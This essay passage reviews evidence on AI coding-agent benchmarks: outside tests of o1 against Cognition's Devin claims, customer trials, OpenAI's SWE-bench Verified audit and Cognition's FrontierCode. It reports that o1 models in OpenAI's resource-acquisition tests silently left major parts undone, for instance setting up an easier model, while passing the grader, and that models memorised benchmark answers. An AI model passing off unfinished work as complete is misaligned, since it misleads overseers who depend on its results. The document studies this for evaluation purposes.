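Outsiders could not rerun Cognition's o1 test because Cognition kept Devin-Base and cognition-golden private. Other researchers tested the o1 models in their own agents, and several found small gains or none. Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues collected many of these results on the website *Reasoning Model Evaluations*. The scores are now out of date, as the best model on Cybench, one of the benchmarks below, has since reached 93%.

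### o1 in other agents

The compilers themselves ran one of the tests, GAIA, which consists of practical questions that require reasoning, web browsing and other tools. In a standard agent, o1-mini answered 37% correctly and GPT-4o 35%. The two-point gap is too small to show which model is better, since even with 300 questions each score would have a standard error of almost three points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's general-purpose model of the time, reached 58%.

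CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce a published study's results by running the study's code, and o1-mini again did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional-level hacking contests, and the compilers recorded no significant improvement with o1-preview. The Cybench scores that Epoch AI lists correspond to about four solved tasks for o1-preview and seven for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

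| | o1 model | o1 score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | o1-mini | 37% | 35% | 58% |
| CORE-Bench | o1-mini | 24.4% | – | 37.8% |
| Cybench | o1-preview | 10% | – | 18% |

These results limit Cognition's finding without refuting it. Two of the three tests used o1-mini, which had less general knowledge than GPT-4o, and this may have lowered its GAIA score. Only GAIA has a score for GPT-4o. Cognition claimed only that an o1 model beat GPT-4o, which could be true even if the o1 model lost to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

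The agent software differed too. Cognition had learned how to prompt o1, and results from an agent whose prompts had not been revised for o1 might understate what the model could do.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 solved none of 50 SWE-bench problems with the SWE-Agent software, while the same company's V3 solved 12. R1 probably scored zero because it could not work within that agent, rather than because it could not program. More reasoning did not reliably help OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved 27 problems at its low reasoning setting and 25 at its high one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

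The compilation also includes a Turing Institute test of automated software exploitation, in which o1-preview had the highest success rate of the models tested, at 65%. The compilers warn about selective reporting, but the disappointing agent results became public anyway, so the unpublished results are probably no more favourable to o1.

Rao and colleagues tested o1 on unsolvable planning problems, which bears on Cognition's remark that o1-preview was less likely to be confidently wrong. It identified 27% of them as impossible and produced a false plan for 54%. GPT-4o may have done even worse, but a developer could not rely on o1 to stop when a task was impossible.

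Epoch AI tested whether GPT-4o could match o1-preview on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, if it used as much computation. The two methods it tried raised GPT-4o's accuracy, but o1-preview stayed well ahead. This weakens the case for spending the same money on repeated GPT-4o attempts, though only for exam questions. However, Epoch AI's current table shows the two models almost level on the Diamond subset of GPQA, at 50% and 49%, so o1-preview's advantage is less certain than it first looked.

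### OpenAI's and METR's tests

OpenAI's system card for o1, the safety report on the full model, included agent results on SWE-bench Verified, a curated set of 500 SWE-bench problems. The highest score among the models tested was o1-preview's 41.3%, and the full o1 scored 40.9%. The scores measured success on a single attempt at each problem, and the models could not see the tests. OpenAI thought better agent software or further training would probably raise o1's score.

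The full o1 was much better than o1-preview at programming contests but no better at repairing real code, so the contest results that OpenAI promoted at launch did not reliably predict skill at repair.

OpenAI also tested whether its models could acquire resources on their own. One task was to build a program that controls access to the OpenAI API, and another was to get an open-source language model running on a server. GPT-4o had earlier scored 0% in an OpenAI assessment of this type. The o1 models did well on smaller parts of the tasks and occasionally passed the automatic grader on a whole task.

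OpenAI inspected every passing run by hand and found that the models had silently left major parts of the task undone. In several runs, for example, the model had set up an easier language model than the one the task required. OpenAI therefore did not count the runs as passes. It had seen the same problem with GPT-4o.

That finding is relevant to Cognition's benchmark, which uses evaluator agents for some of its grading. OpenAI's grader passed work that only looked finished, and OpenAI found the mistake because people read the runs. Cognition's staff also reviewed evidence from its evaluators, but a screenshot of a working program would not have shown that the model had been substituted.

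METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models work on their own, tested o1-preview and o1-mini on general autonomy and on AI research tasks. It found that neither outperformed the best public model it had already evaluated, but said it could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities.

METR's time-horizon measurements are more favorable to o1. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch AI lists about 20 minutes for o1-preview, 9 for GPT-4o and 11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is the best outside support for Cognition's result because it directly compares o1-preview with GPT-4o on multi-step tasks.

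A 20-minute horizon is now short; the longest on Epoch AI's list is 17 hours and 25 minutes, about 50 times as long. On Epoch AI's general capability index, o1-preview ranked second of 71 models at its release and is now tied for 151st of 247.

### Customers' trials of Devin

Devin became generally available in December 2024, and some early customers counted its successes. Their trials tested the whole product, whatever models it contained, so they do not show how well o1 itself performed.

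Answer.AI, a research company, documented 20 tasks it gave Devin over a month in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin failed at 14 and succeeded at 3, and the other 3 were inconclusive. The tasks covered new projects, research and changes to existing code. Two of the three successes were among the team's first attempts, so its early impression was much better than the overall results. The team found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, and was most frustrated by the time it spent trying to rescue failed attempts.

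An engineer at the AI company Liquid AI had a similar experience in *Testing Devin* (2024). Devin fully completed one of ten tasks on the company's chat application, the simplest, and partly completed another, at a cost of $212. By April the engineer was more positive. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares Devin to having three to five interns per engineer and calls $500 a month a good investment, but reports that AI still failed when tasks became slightly more complex.

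Even if all three inconclusive results count as successes, Devin's success rate at Answer.AI was 30%. A few months earlier, Cognition had reported 74.2% for Devin [production] on cognition-golden. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because cognition-golden allows partial credit and Devin had practised on similar tasks. A customer who took 74.2% as the chance that Devin would finish a job would have greatly overestimated it.

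### Errors and leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark it had helped to create. The audit covered the 138 of 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes that the description did not include. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the full set, so a model that wrote correct code but missed the hidden requirements might score no higher than about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time.

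A model could pass the flawed tests if it had memorized the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized details of each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. In one case Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification code. On another task, GPT-5.2's chain of thought contained memorized information about when the project had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required.

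OpenAI recommended another public benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and called for more privately written tests. Private tests keep the answers out of training data, but outsiders can't audit them as OpenAI did. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset.

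### From Junior Developer Evals to FrontierCode

Cognition was still publishing very little about its tests in September 2025, when it added Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Devin. It said the new version was more than twice as fast and "12% better" on its Junior Developer Evals, another internal benchmark. The 12% claim is harder to interpret than the o1 chart because Cognition had rebuilt Devin for the new model, so the gain combines the effects of the model and the agent. The figure could also be either a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. A score of 50%, for example, would rise to 56% in the first case and 62% in the second.

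Cognition disclosed much more with FrontierCode in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers, the developers who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The first version had 150 tasks. Each tests whether the maintainer would accept the agent's change, which requires more than working code.

Some of each task's criteria are blockers, which cover faults that would make a maintainer reject the change. Cognition gives a change zero if it fails any blocker. Otherwise, the score is the weighted share of all criteria that the change meets, including lesser ones such as style. Any score above zero therefore means the change was good enough to accept, which was not true of partial credit on cognition-golden.

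The grading uses ordinary tests to check what the code does. Cognition also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the fault. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of a multi-line warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, but the warning could split in two if someone later changed where the function sends its output. The maintainer had made this mistake a blocker, so the attempt scored zero.

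For FrontierCode, Cognition published the number of tasks and runs, the scoring rule and exact scores, all of which were missing or incomplete for cognition-golden. It also described how task authors look for grading errors. They try to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then write a valid but unusual one to see whether the grader rejects it.

Some of the information needed to check Cognition's results is still missing. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, although it offers evaluations to all model creators. Its main accuracy figure is also unclear, because the same announcement describes the 81% improvement both as fewer false positives and as fewer misclassifications of every kind.

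FrontierCode also deliberately tests requirements that its prompts do not state. Its "thoroughness" criteria cover things an agent should infer, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the prompt does not mention. OpenAI had criticised SWE-bench Verified for testing things absent from the description. Unstated requirements are fair when any good engineer would expect them, but outsiders cannot check whether the private tasks include arbitrary ones.

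FrontierCode does not isolate the model's contribution as well as the Devin-Base test did. Epoch AI notes that models run in different agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so a score partly reflects the agent.

On 27 October 2026 Cognition released a harder version with larger tasks, 43% more blockers and projects from 55% more code repositories. The scores below come from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

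| | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

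### Cognition's models on its own benchmark

Cognition now both trains and tests coding models. Some developers object that a company's benchmark is likely to resemble its training data, which would give its own models an advantage even if nobody cheats. They have reason for concern about Cognition. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) wrote in *SWE-1.7* that Cognition had applied its principles of good software engineering first in FrontierCode and then in training the SWE-1.7 model. All ten researchers credited with FrontierCode are also authors of the SWE-1.7 post.

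The scores for SWE-1.7 are consistent with the objection. Cognition built the model from an existing one, Kimi K2.7, and Cognition's training raised the score by 12.2 points on FrontierCode 1.1, 8.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.3 on SWE-Bench Multilingual. The largest gain was on FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, but Kimi also had the most room to improve there because it started at 30.1%.

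SWE-2, which Cognition built from Kimi K3, fits that pattern less well. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the training added 5.8 points on both FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 4, an outside benchmark. SWE-2 also led Kimi K3 by 6.2 points on the new tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, so Cognition had evidently not just trained the model to do well on the older tasks. But both versions of FrontierCode use much the same grading method, so Cognition may still have trained SWE-2 to suit its graders' preferences.

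Cognition also published unfavorable results for its own models. SWE-1.7 scored below Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on FrontierCode 1.1, and SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth of the eight models in the table when the tasks changed.

Artificial Analysis, an outside company, now also runs Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark. Its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* tests agents three times on each of 132 tasks and reports the time and cost per task. Attempts that gain prohibited access to solutions score zero, and Cognition supplies the tools that detect them. Artificial Analysis can therefore check Cognition's scores independently, but it still depends on Cognition's tasks.
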